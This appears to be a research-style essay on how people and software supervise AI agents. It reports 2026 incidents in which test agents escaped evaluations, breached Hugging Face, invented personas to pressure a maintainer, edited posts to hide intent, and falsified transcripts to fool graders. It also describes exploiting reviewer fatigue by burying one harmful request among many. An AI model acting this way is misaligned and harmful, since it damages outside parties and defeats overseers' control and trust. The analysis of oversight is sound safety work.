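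If the intruder needed only three minutes to reach the records, even the software would be too late. The company would then depend on barriers already in place, such as keeping the records on a network the first machine couldn't reach.

### What a wrong shutdown costs

Whether software should act without waiting for a person depends on how likely the alert is to be real and how much the company would lose from each mistake. Let p be the probability that the alert is real, L the loss if the company waits for a person during a real attack, and C the cost of disconnecting a machine that nobody had attacked. Acting at once is better on average when p × L > (1 − p) × C, that is, when p > C ÷ (C + L).

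Suppose waiting during a real attack costs €500,000 whichever machine the intruder is on.

| Machine | Cost of a wrong disconnection | Probability needed to act without a person |
|---|---|---|
| An office laptop | €25 | 0.005% |
| An online shop's payment server | €15,000 | 2.9% |
| A controller that runs a factory line | €500,000 | 50% |

Real attacks are rare, so even good detection software has trouble being right 50% of the times it disconnects a machine. Suppose it examines 50,000 suspicious events in a year, of which ten are real attacks. If it catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 0.2% of the harmless events, it will disconnect machines 109 times and be right nine times, or about 8% of the time. On these numbers, the company should let the software disconnect laptops and the payment server on its own, but require a person's approval before it disconnects the factory controller.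 People would still govern all three, because they would write the rule for the laptops and payment server and decide each case for the controller.

The formula treats each mistake as separate, but the worst mistakes affect many machines at once. In July 2024 CrowdStrike, a security company, sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. Stopping the update didn't undo the damage, because people had to repair many of the computers by hand. An automatic shutdown rule could fail in the same way if it misclassified a routine software update as an attack and disconnected every machine that had installed it. Requiring a person's approval to disconnect more than a set number of machines would contain such an error, but it would also help an attacker who was on more machines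 than that.

### Automated attacks and autonomous ones

Attacks ran at machine speed before AI agents existed. In 2003 a self-copying program called Slammer infected more than 90% of the vulnerable computers on the Internet within about ten minutes. Slammer was automated. It repeated steps its writer had fixed in advance, so a defender could stop it by blocking one kind of traffic. An autonomous attacker starts with a goal and chooses its own steps, so it may look for another way in when a defender blocks the first.

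Defensive tools differ in the same way. Automated software, which was enough in the example above, follows rules that people can check beforehand, such as when to disconnect a machine. An autonomous agent investigates an alert and picks its own response, so nobody can list everything it might do.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well advanced AI models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, using simulated networks called cyber ranges. An agent gets a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, and works on it for many steps. In July 2026, AISI ran seven models 122 times on two ranges, according to its *Incident Report*. To find out the most the models could do, it gave them open Internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

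Commercial customers get the same models with the filters on, so results from a range overstate what an ordinary customer could do. The results may be closer to what a criminal group could do with a model it runs itself. Unless the range includes a security team, a completed challenge also gives little evidence of whether a real one would have noticed the attack in time. Some of AISI's instructions were also wrong, which led agents to conclude that they couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the task.

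OpenAI uses a different kind of test, ExploitGym, in which a model must turn a known vulnerability into a working attack. OpenAI reports that its models have solved 700 of the 898 tasks at least once across many attempts, and some of the remaining 198 may be impossible. A solved task shows that a model can break one program through one flaw. To attack a company, a model would have to combine many such steps while analysts looked for it. In July 2026, agents taking this test attacked a real company in this way.

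### Who noticed, and when

Agents in OpenAI's test escaped their closed environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for material that would help them pass. Two weeks later, agents in AISI's ranges also acted against outsiders. The three organisations have published enough detail to compare how quickly people responded.

| Defender | Early sign | What people did | Time between them | Whom they told |
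|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Agents ran their first command on its servers on 11 July | Cut the intruder's network access on 13 July | About 46 hours | Law enforcement and the public |
| OpenAI | An alert on 27 June about agents scanning its research network | Halted the test by 20 July | About three weeks | Hugging Face, the maker of the flawed software and the public |
| AISI | Agents began acting against outsiders on 25 July | Ended all the runs on 28 July | Up to three days | GitHub, other affected parties and the public |

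These intervals are far longer than the half hour in the timing example. The attackers were fast, but most of the delay came before anyone who could stop them understood what was happening.

### A weekend at Hugging Face

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions the attacker took over four and a half days, including a weekend. The actions averaged one every 22 seconds overall and one every 11 seconds on Saturday 11 July. No analyst could have approved or refused each action at that rate.

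The attack on Hugging Face was slow enough for people to respond. The agents ran their first command on one of the company's servers at 16:07 UTC on Saturday and gained administrator rights over several groups of servers at 22:43. An engineer who got a clear alert at the start would have had more than six hours to wake up, read the evidence and disconnect the first machines. According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during the attack, but the company didn't escalate them or piece them together in time.

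Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-assisted triage with eventually connecting the signals. The company says it has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week. Given the timings above, this change would have left hours to spare if the software had recognised the alert as serious.

The attack had already slowed by the time Hugging Face's security team cut the intruder's access on Monday. The records show 7,677 actions on Saturday, 3,892 on Sunday and 1,130 on Monday. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that many of the agents' test runs ended early on Sunday, and they don't know why. On their evidence, Hugging Face's staff stopped what remained of the attack, which might have done more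 damage if the runs had lasted longer. The company found no tampering with the models and datasets its users rely on.

AI also helped people understand the attack afterwards. At one minute for each action, a person would have needed about 293 hours to read the whole record. Hugging Face says AI agents did "in hours what would usually take days", but this is the company's own estimate, made without a comparison team. Vectra AI, which sells attack-detection tools, gives a shorter time of about one hour. Elastic, which also sells security tools, says its existing rules already watch for the kinds of behaviour involved, but it made that claim after the attack.

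Hugging Face first tried to use commercial AI models for this analysis, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the evidence was full of attack commands. The AI companies had built these filters to stop attackers, and nobody could quickly make an exception for a victim. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model, which anybody can download, and ran it on its own machines.

### The alert of 27 June

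OpenAI had more chances to stop its agents than Hugging Face did. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the Internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Staff traced the scanning to the ExploitGym test and found that the agents were using a shared software store as a message board. The staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop the test.

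A week later the agents' activity overloaded the store. OpenAI found that the agents had gained administrator rights over it and took it offline on 5 July. OpenAI repaired the flaw it knew about and reported it to the software's maker. It resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, when, according to OpenAI, its incident-response leaders didn't yet understand what the agents' messages to each other meant. The next day agents found a new way to communicate and reached the Internet again.

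On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July. A new alert on 19 July led OpenAI's investigators to stolen Hugging Face credentials. When they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, they learned that it had already done so because the intruder had used them, and OpenAI realised only then that the intrusion had come from its own test.

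The staff on call in June could have stopped the run, so they had what Sterz and colleagues call causal power. They also knew a good deal about what the agents were doing, but they did not understand where it could lead. A faster machine on their side would have helped only if it also changed their judgement or acted without it.

OpenAI's new procedure is meant to stop a test when people are unsure, rather than let it continue as happened in June. The company's monitoring software, which reads the models' written reasoning as well as their actions, should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. If staff are paged about a severe alert and can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a system that ends a test if nobody responds. A mistaken pause usually just loses some research time, so by the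 formula above, pausing is justified even when an alert is fairly unlikely to be real.

An hour would be far too long for the 22-minute attack but short enough for the one on Hugging Face. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. But the company made that estimate when it already knew what to look for, and the page would have helped only if someone had acted on it. Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover OpenAI's response, so the account of who knew what inside the company comes from OpenAI's own report.

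### A maintainer refuses the code

AISI had given its agents Internet access so they could download tools, so the agents didn't escape from anything. In ten of the 122 runs, they instead used that access to take 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The rate for Mythos 5 isn't reliable, because one agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

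In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It looked up the maintainers, invented several people, and used them to pressure one maintainer into accepting the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the change. A member of the public was also suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment, where it could do no harm.

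The maintainer didn't need to act quickly, because the code stayed out of the project no matter how many messages the agent sent. A human in the loop can defend well against a fast attacker when delay is harmless. On a live network, the same person would have given the attacker more time with every message they stopped to read.

One refusal doesn't show that maintainers usually resist this sort of pressure. Before 2024, accounts that many investigators believe were fake urged the tired maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, to share control of it. He eventually did, and his new colleague hid a backdoor in it. A Microsoft engineer discovered the backdoor by chance after noticing that logins had become slightly slower. AISI says that in several cases its agent failed only because people were vigilant.

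AISI's staff reacted quickly once they had an alert. On the morning of 28 July, general security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team running the tests began investigating within minutes, found the malicious change, and had stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour. But the agents had been acting against outsiders since 25 July, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. It is now building monitoring that can block an action as it happens. According to the law firm Lowenstein, GitHub suspended the account the agent had created and helped notify the people the agent had contacted.

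On 30 July, Anthropic also disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The evaluations went back to April, so the public heard about the earliest at least three months later.

### Alignment, security, or both

People who study these incidents disagree about what went wrong, and therefore about whether better human response would prevent the next one.

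One group sees this as a failure of alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) calls the conduct "genie behavior", after the spirit that grants a wish in a way nobody wanted. AISI never told its agents to deceive anyone, but some did, even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face despite recognising that it was outside their task.

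OpenAI's review of the main model's training supports this reading. The model sometimes earned rewards for getting around the limits of its environment, and it did so more often as one of its training runs went on. If training produces the behaviour, more capable models will probably attempt it more often and hide it better, and closing one gap in a network will mostly lead them to look for another. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

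Many security practitioners blame the breach on ordinary negligence. OpenAI gave many agents the same password to the shared store and let its tests continue after an alert. At Hugging Face, one misconfigured account had administrator rights over several groups of servers. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) stresses the missed warnings and the gaps in monitoring. On this view, incidents should cluster at organisations with weak controls and become rare at those that fix them, even as models improve. The main difficulty with this view is that the agents also used several previously unknown flaws. No company can patch a flaw that nobody knows about, although separate layers of protection can limit what an intruder gains from it.

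The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor try to combine the two accounts in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They agree with the security practitioners that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But they don't think those methods will be enough for more capable agents unless companies keep investing in what they call control, meaning limits and checks outside the model. They expect an extra dollar spent on control to do more good than one spent on alignment. They also point out that these agents came to public attention while they were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks. If that pattern holds, people will get further warnings before a disaster. An incident that was both severe and well hidden would be evidence against their view, and so would a breakout from a company that had all the known controls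 in place.

One of OpenAI's findings doesn't fully fit any of these accounts. In preliminary experiments, giving a model the instructions and software that customers use cut its tendency to attack outside systems during the test more than a hundredfold. This easy change to the model's working conditions apparently curbed attacks that its training had not prevented. Wijk and colleagues say the July tests launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Even if a hundredfold reduction had applied to those 700, seven would still have joined, and a single agent could find a stolen password and share it.

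Companies could help settle the argument by counting agents' attempts to leave their environment separately from their successes. Better alignment should reduce the number of agents that try, while better control should leave that number roughly the same but reduce how many get out. A company that reports only breaches can't tell whether the number is low because its model rarely tries to leave or because its controls stop it, so it won't know which it is relying on when it installs the next model.

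Anyone counting attempts needs accurate records, and so does a responder with half an hour to rule out a false alarm. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, always on a small scale, to try to fool the software that graded the test. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors see, and that it found little evidence of agents trying to deceive human reviewers. Responders can rely on those logs only while the agents cannot write to them.

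## How well do people supervise machines that outperform them?

A responder with accurate logs and time to read them can still make the wrong decision, as OpenAI's staff did in June when they let the test continue. Psychologists studied such lapses long before AI agents existed. In 1948 Norman Mackworth reported an experiment in which people watched a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours, looking for occasional double jumps. After about half an hour they began to miss more of them, although they had nothing else to do.

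In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge observed that engineers who automate a factory or an aircraft usually leave a person to watch the system and take over when it fails. That person gets little practice, so their skills fade, and they may not know what the system was doing just before the failure. Yet they have to handle the cases the engineers couldn't automate. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same problem arises with AI agents, because people who delegate more of their work have fewer occasions to look for evidence and question it.

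Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine too readily. It can lead a person to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or to follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. The temptation to trust the machine grows as it improves. If a code-checking tool is right 99 times in 100, a maintainer who always agrees with it will also be right 99% of the time, but will never catch one of its mistakes.

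### Does adding a person improve the result?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, an AI system did alone, and the two did together. On average, the two together did better than people alone but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

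The results are given as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (spread) of individual scores, with a slight correction for small samples. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the pair scored about 2.3 points lower.

| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
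| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the person was stronger | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for choices among set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

Pairs did worse than the better partner alone when the AI was stronger than the person, and when the task was a choice among set options, such as accept or refuse. A gatekeeper supervising a stronger machine usually faces both conditions. One of the pooled studies used the same screen layout, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the pair 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81%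 of the time and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine.

This matters more as machines improve. Over 1,000 hotel reviews, the AI alone would make 270 mistakes, and a person working with it would make 310. Because a review is either fake or genuine, each time people depart from the AI's answer they either correct a mistake or create one, and these participants would create 40 more than they corrected.

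Suppose an AI has an error rate of e, and a person overrules a share h of its mistakes and a share f of its correct answers. The person reduces the number of mistakes only if h × e > f × (1 − e), that is, if h ÷ f > (1 − e) ÷ e. If the error rate is 27%, the person must be more than 2.7 times as likely to overrule a mistake as a correct answer. If it is 1%, they must be more than 99 times as likely. So if the machine kept improving and the supervisor's skill stayed the same, the supervisor would at some point add more mistakes than they removed.

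That calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but at many gates they aren't. If letting a mistake through is 20 times as bad as overruling a correct answer, the required ratio falls from 99 to about 5. A person can lower a system's average accuracy and still be worth having if they stop some of the rare disasters. Most of the pooled experiments didn't test for that.

The experiments also predate today's agents, and their results vary widely. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the work between the person and the machine in advance, and their small average gain could easily be due to chance.

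### What people do when an agent asks permission

A person supervising an AI agent approves or rejects its repeated requests to run commands or change files. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for this approval by default. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing that default with "auto mode", in which software checks each action. The company published a test of human reviewers to justify the change.

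Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research firm, worked on a coding task. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing, because only the text on the screen had changed. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

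Anthropic was defending a product decision. The testers had no files of their own to lose, and someone guarding a real customer database might read more carefully. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline compares different people at different points in their sessions. Anthropic also doesn't give the number of testers behind the 17% and the 5%. Still, the test recorded what people did instead of asking them what they usually do.

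Approval fatigue explains only part of the result. Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, only slightly fewer than when they were tired. Perhaps they had learned to click through approval requests in earlier work, didn't understand the command, or saw no reason to care.

In ordinary use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many click by reflex, but the approval rate alone can't show that, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in 1,000 were harmful. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts work, and this contrast is better evidence of reflexive approval. People seem to look harder at a proposal they can have an opinion about, although many of those rejections may concern taste rather than danger.

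Claude Code users can also disable every permission prompt with a setting that Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations (*How we built Claude Code auto mode*). A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 about how they handle agents' permission requests. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Most said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. One interviewee said they wouldn't read anything with three hours left before a deadline.

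The volunteers were describing their own habits, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that the decline was larger than they admitted. Comparison with Anthropic's test also suggests this, since nearly half of the volunteers said they read carefully, but fewer than one in seven people in the test refused a dangerous command. The groups and tasks differed, so the gap doesn't measure how much people overrate themselves.

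After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether that approach complied with their refusals. A reviewer in that position may be attentive and still lack causal power, because refusing one command doesn't stop the agent from using another to get the same result.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) examines what happens when supervision fails, using 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of agents mishandling files. Most described actual harm, such as wiped drives and leaked passwords, while others demonstrated an attack or a weakness. Among the cases with harm or a demonstrated attack where the outcome was known, 40% involved permanent loss of some or all of the user's data or another irreversible effect, such as a leak.

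Failures of user review were a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request didn't show what the action would do, and a few reports involved both. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever somebody has hidden in the script, which even a careful reader can't judge from the command. The model was a factor in 168 reports, and the software that runs its commands was a factor in 218.

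People post about disasters, not uneventful days, so these counts can't show how often review fails. They do show that in some cases more attention wouldn't have been enough, because the screen lacked the information needed for a good decision.

### One harmful action in 1,000

People can catch more harm when they are asked to review fewer actions. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, and one is harmful. Software ranks the actions by apparent risk and sends the riskiest to a reviewer, whose attention drops as the number of requests rises. The system catches the harmful action only if the software sends it to the reviewer and the reviewer refuses it, so the last column is the product of the two before it.

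| Requests a day | Chance that the harmful action is among them | Chance that the reviewer refuses it | Chance of catching the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| 200 | 95% | 15% | 14% |
| 50 | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| 20 | 60% | 70% | 42% |
| 5 | 30% | 85% | 26% |

Over 1,000 days, a reviewer who saw everything would stop about 50 harmful actions, while one who saw 20 requests a day would stop about 420. Showing the reviewer fewer requests helps as long as the reviewer's detection rate rises by a larger factor than the share of harmful actions the software passes on falls. Cutting from 20 requests to five would mean fewer harmful actions were stopped, because that share would halve and the detection rate, already 70%, could not double to compensate.

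The gain depends on how well the software ranks the actions. If it picked 50 at random, the harmful one would be among them 5% of the time and the reviewer would catch it 2.5% of the time, half as often as when reading everything. To match reading everything, the software must include the harmful action at least 10% of the time. That is only twice the rate of random selection, but an attacker who learns how the ranking works can make a harmful action look routine.

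Anthropic's measurements give less reason for hope. If a filter kept reviewers blocking dangerous commands at the early rate of 17% instead of the late rate of 5%, they would catch more harm as long as the filter sent them more than 5 ÷ 17, or about 29%, of those commands. But even if it sent them all of the dangerous commands, reviewers would still approve 83%. Reducing the number of requests can restore a reviewer's attention, but it doesn't supply skill or motivation that the reviewer lacked at the start.

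Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, found the same pattern in a simulation of 125 agent actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity C and then gets worse. After ℓ requests, the chance of catching one is r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)). With a capacity of 25, that chance is 100% at the 25th request, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards. Sending every action for review let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while the best policy sent 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through.

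An attacker can exploit this fatigue by hiding one harmful request among many harmless ones. When Turan's software sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless requests were enough to get the harmful one approved 40% of the time. When it sent 26%, the attack failed until the attacker had added about 100 harmless requests.

The simulation involved no human reviewers, and its formula assumes the decline, so it shows what would follow from fatigue, not how quickly people tire. Turan acknowledges this and names a study of real reviewers as the next step. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, while Anthropic's testers started at about 17%.

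Turan also had a language model judge the 125 actions in the role of three different reviewers. The "pragmatic" reviewer rated 87 of them safe and the "cautious" one 45. Agreement among the three was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. If human reviewers differ as much, an organisation has to decide how much risk it will accept before it can measure how well its reviewers are doing.

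### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

People may learn better ways to supervise agents than reading every request. Anthropic looked for evidence of this in Claude Code usage records in a February 2026 study. According to Blockchain News, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people who had used it about 750 times. The share of turns in which users interrupted the agent also rose, from about 5% to 9%.

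In Baum and Laux's terms, these users moved from "in the loop" to "on the loop". News outlets interpreted the second figure differently. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* emphasises that experienced users step in more often when something looks unusual. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says these users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit, since the rate nearly doubled but rose by only four interruptions per 100 turns.

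Some of this increase may have little to do with vigilance. Users who approve each action can stop the agent by saying no, but after switching to automatic approval, they can stop it only by interrupting. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic text reposted by The Greek Courier, notes that some users may have switched simply to suit their preferences, since Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time. People who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the tool enough to keep using it.

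Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The interruption figures give the objection some support, because experienced users didn't just stop watching. But the figures don't measure how many harmful actions users prevented. To measure that, a company would have to plant harmful actions and compare how often new and experienced users caught them.

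Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which tired people approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, and developers then use those approvals to train the next system. That system would get better at winning approval, but its work might not improve. Mitchell and colleagues don't show this happening. Based on their interviews, Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools learning from past decisions shouldn't treat repeated clicks on "allow" as a lasting preference.

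### When the machine argues for its own request

An agent can explain why a person should approve its request, and AI systems have become very good at changing people's minds in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated their agreement again. The table shows how much agreement changed compared with people who had a neutral chat about something else.

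| Human persuaders | Change they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours, and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. Coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. In the fourth experiment, the AI raised more than three times as much money for a charity as professional canvassers did, after subtracting what people gave following a neutral chat.

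The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it could deliver. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. People's views shifted more in conversations with more checkable claims, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. People who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

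A reviewer who judges a request mainly by the explanation attached to it may have the same weakness. An agent can produce 30 reasons for a change in the time it takes a person to check one. But the people in these experiments had no duty to get the answer right, no records to consult, and nothing to lose by changing their minds. They were also discussing political questions on which reasonable people differ, whereas a maintainer can run the code and see what it does, however well anyone argued for it. A 13-point shift on an opinion scale doesn't show what share of harmful requests reviewers would approve.

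The AI systems in the experiments were instructed to persuade people, unlike a typical agent asking to delete a file. Some agents still try to persuade. In the AISI test, one invented several people to pressure a maintainer, but the attempt failed.

Most of the AI's effect on opinions faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again five to ten months later, it had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. This matters for an election campaign, but it helps little when a person has to approve an agent's actions, because the agent needs approval only once. The person may have doubts the next morning, after the agent has already acted on the approval and, for example, deleted a database.

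This research suggests two defences. An organisation could limit how much an agent may write in support of a request and leave the reviewer time to check it. In the experiments, such a limit removed the AI's lead over the debaters, but the AI still changed minds about as much as they did. The organisation could also warn reviewers that the text is meant to persuade them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that people were less persuaded when they knew that a chatbot was trying to persuade them, even though about 96% of its claims passed an accuracy check. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated hasn't been found to reduce their effect. A notice that a text was written to win approval might therefore help a reviewer more than a notice that a machine wrote it, though neither study tested reviewers.

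### Fewer and clearer requests

A tool can reduce the number of approval requests by making actions reversible. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts or discards them. The agent works without asking about each command, and the user reviews all the changes at the end. The system still asks before the agent opens sensitive files, because nobody can undo a leak. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the user still had to review the changes, and the test doesn't show whether a tired person would spot the damage.

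Reviewing everything at the end is also risky, since an early mistake can ruin all the work that follows. Salerno and colleagues cite a study of 48 people who preferred to confirm some steps along the way. Approving a plan at the start doesn't replace checking the outcome, because the agent may not follow the plan.

Clearer requests should help when the screen doesn't show what matters, as in 31 of the reports on mishandled files. A request could list the files a command will change and show whether those changes can be undone. More explanation isn't always better, though. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between experiments that showed people the AI's explanation or confidence and those that didn't.

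Giving supervisors fewer options may not improve their decisions much until only one is left. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, with seven seconds to pick an action in each. An AI system ruled out unsafe actions, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from. People given two options did no better than people given six. Those given only one did better, but felt less responsible when the drone crashed. The AI in this study never ruled out the right action when there was one. If a less reliable AI left only a wrong action, the mistake would go through unless the person rejected it, and participants rarely rejected every option.

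People can also write rules in advance so that fewer requests reach them, but someone who judges individual cases poorly won't necessarily do better at writing rules. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that people wrote blocked less overreach than approving each action or leaving the review to a model. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", which sent the decisions back to them, and they explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

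### Planted errors, practice and separate roles

Mitchell and colleagues propose several remedies that don't depend on reviewers noticing their own fatigue. They draw on earlier research but don't test the remedies on people who supervise agents.

One way to test a reviewer is to plant known errors among the real requests and see whether the reviewer catches them. Airport screening software similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Planted errors are useful because the organisation knows how many there were, whereas nobody knows how many real errors got through. Anthropic's test of 1,053 people used this method, with one planted error per person.

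It takes many planted errors to measure one person's performance. If a reviewer sees one every other working day and catches 40% of them, then after eight weeks and 20 planted errors the estimate of the true rate would range from about 19% to 61%, which is too wide to tell a good reviewer from a poor one. A team of 20 would see 200 in four weeks, enough to estimate the team's rate to within about seven points. If that rate fell, managers could schedule breaks or reduce the number of requests. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to do well on the measure instead of the job. Reviewers may get good at spotting planted errors that look alike and still miss a kind of attack that none of them imitated.

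Regular practice without AI addresses the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. A maintainer might review one change a week before seeing what the software found. Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI pairs gained most where people were still better than the machine, which gives some reason to expect practice to help there. Practice can't bring a maintainer up to the level of a machine that outperforms the best human experts, but it could preserve their knowledge of what the project is for and what its normal code looks like, which helps in deciding what to question.

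Finally, someone who gains nothing from an action could decide whether to approve it. A developer using a coding agent wants the task finished and also decides whether each step is safe, so every refusal delays their own work. Giving the decision to a colleague removes that conflict, as long as the colleague's manager doesn't reward them for speed. However, the colleague knows less about the task. The developers whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed often judged a request by whether it fitted what they had asked the agent to do, which a colleague would first have to learn.

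Having a separate reviewer for every command would be slow and expensive. In shared software projects, a maintainer already reviews other people's changes once they are finished, which costs less. A company could require a similar review for actions that are hard to undo, such as releasing software or deleting customer records, and let developers approve the rest themselves.

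## Can machines guard the gates on people's behalf?

A program can review every command an AI agent runs, which a human colleague can't do. Anthropic's auto mode already checks a coding agent's actions this way, and platforms and software projects also use machine reviewers. People who rely on a machine reviewer no longer judge each case themselves, so they need some reason to trust its decisions.

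### When checking is easier than doing

The usual argument for trusting a checker is that checking work can be much easier than doing it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes many attempts by hand, but confirming that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. A weaker checker can therefore oversee a stronger worker, as long as the worker has to hand over something the checker can check.

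For example, in 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's pyramid of oranges. The proof combined hundreds of pages with large computer calculations. After years of work, the referees said they were 99% certain it was correct but couldn't check everything. Hales and his colleagues then rewrote the proof in a form that software could check, and finished in 2014. In such a proof, every step must follow from earlier ones by one of a few fixed rules. A small program, the kernel, checks each step and rejects the proof if any step fails. One of the systems they used, HOL Light, has a kernel of a few hundred lines, short enough for a person to read in full.

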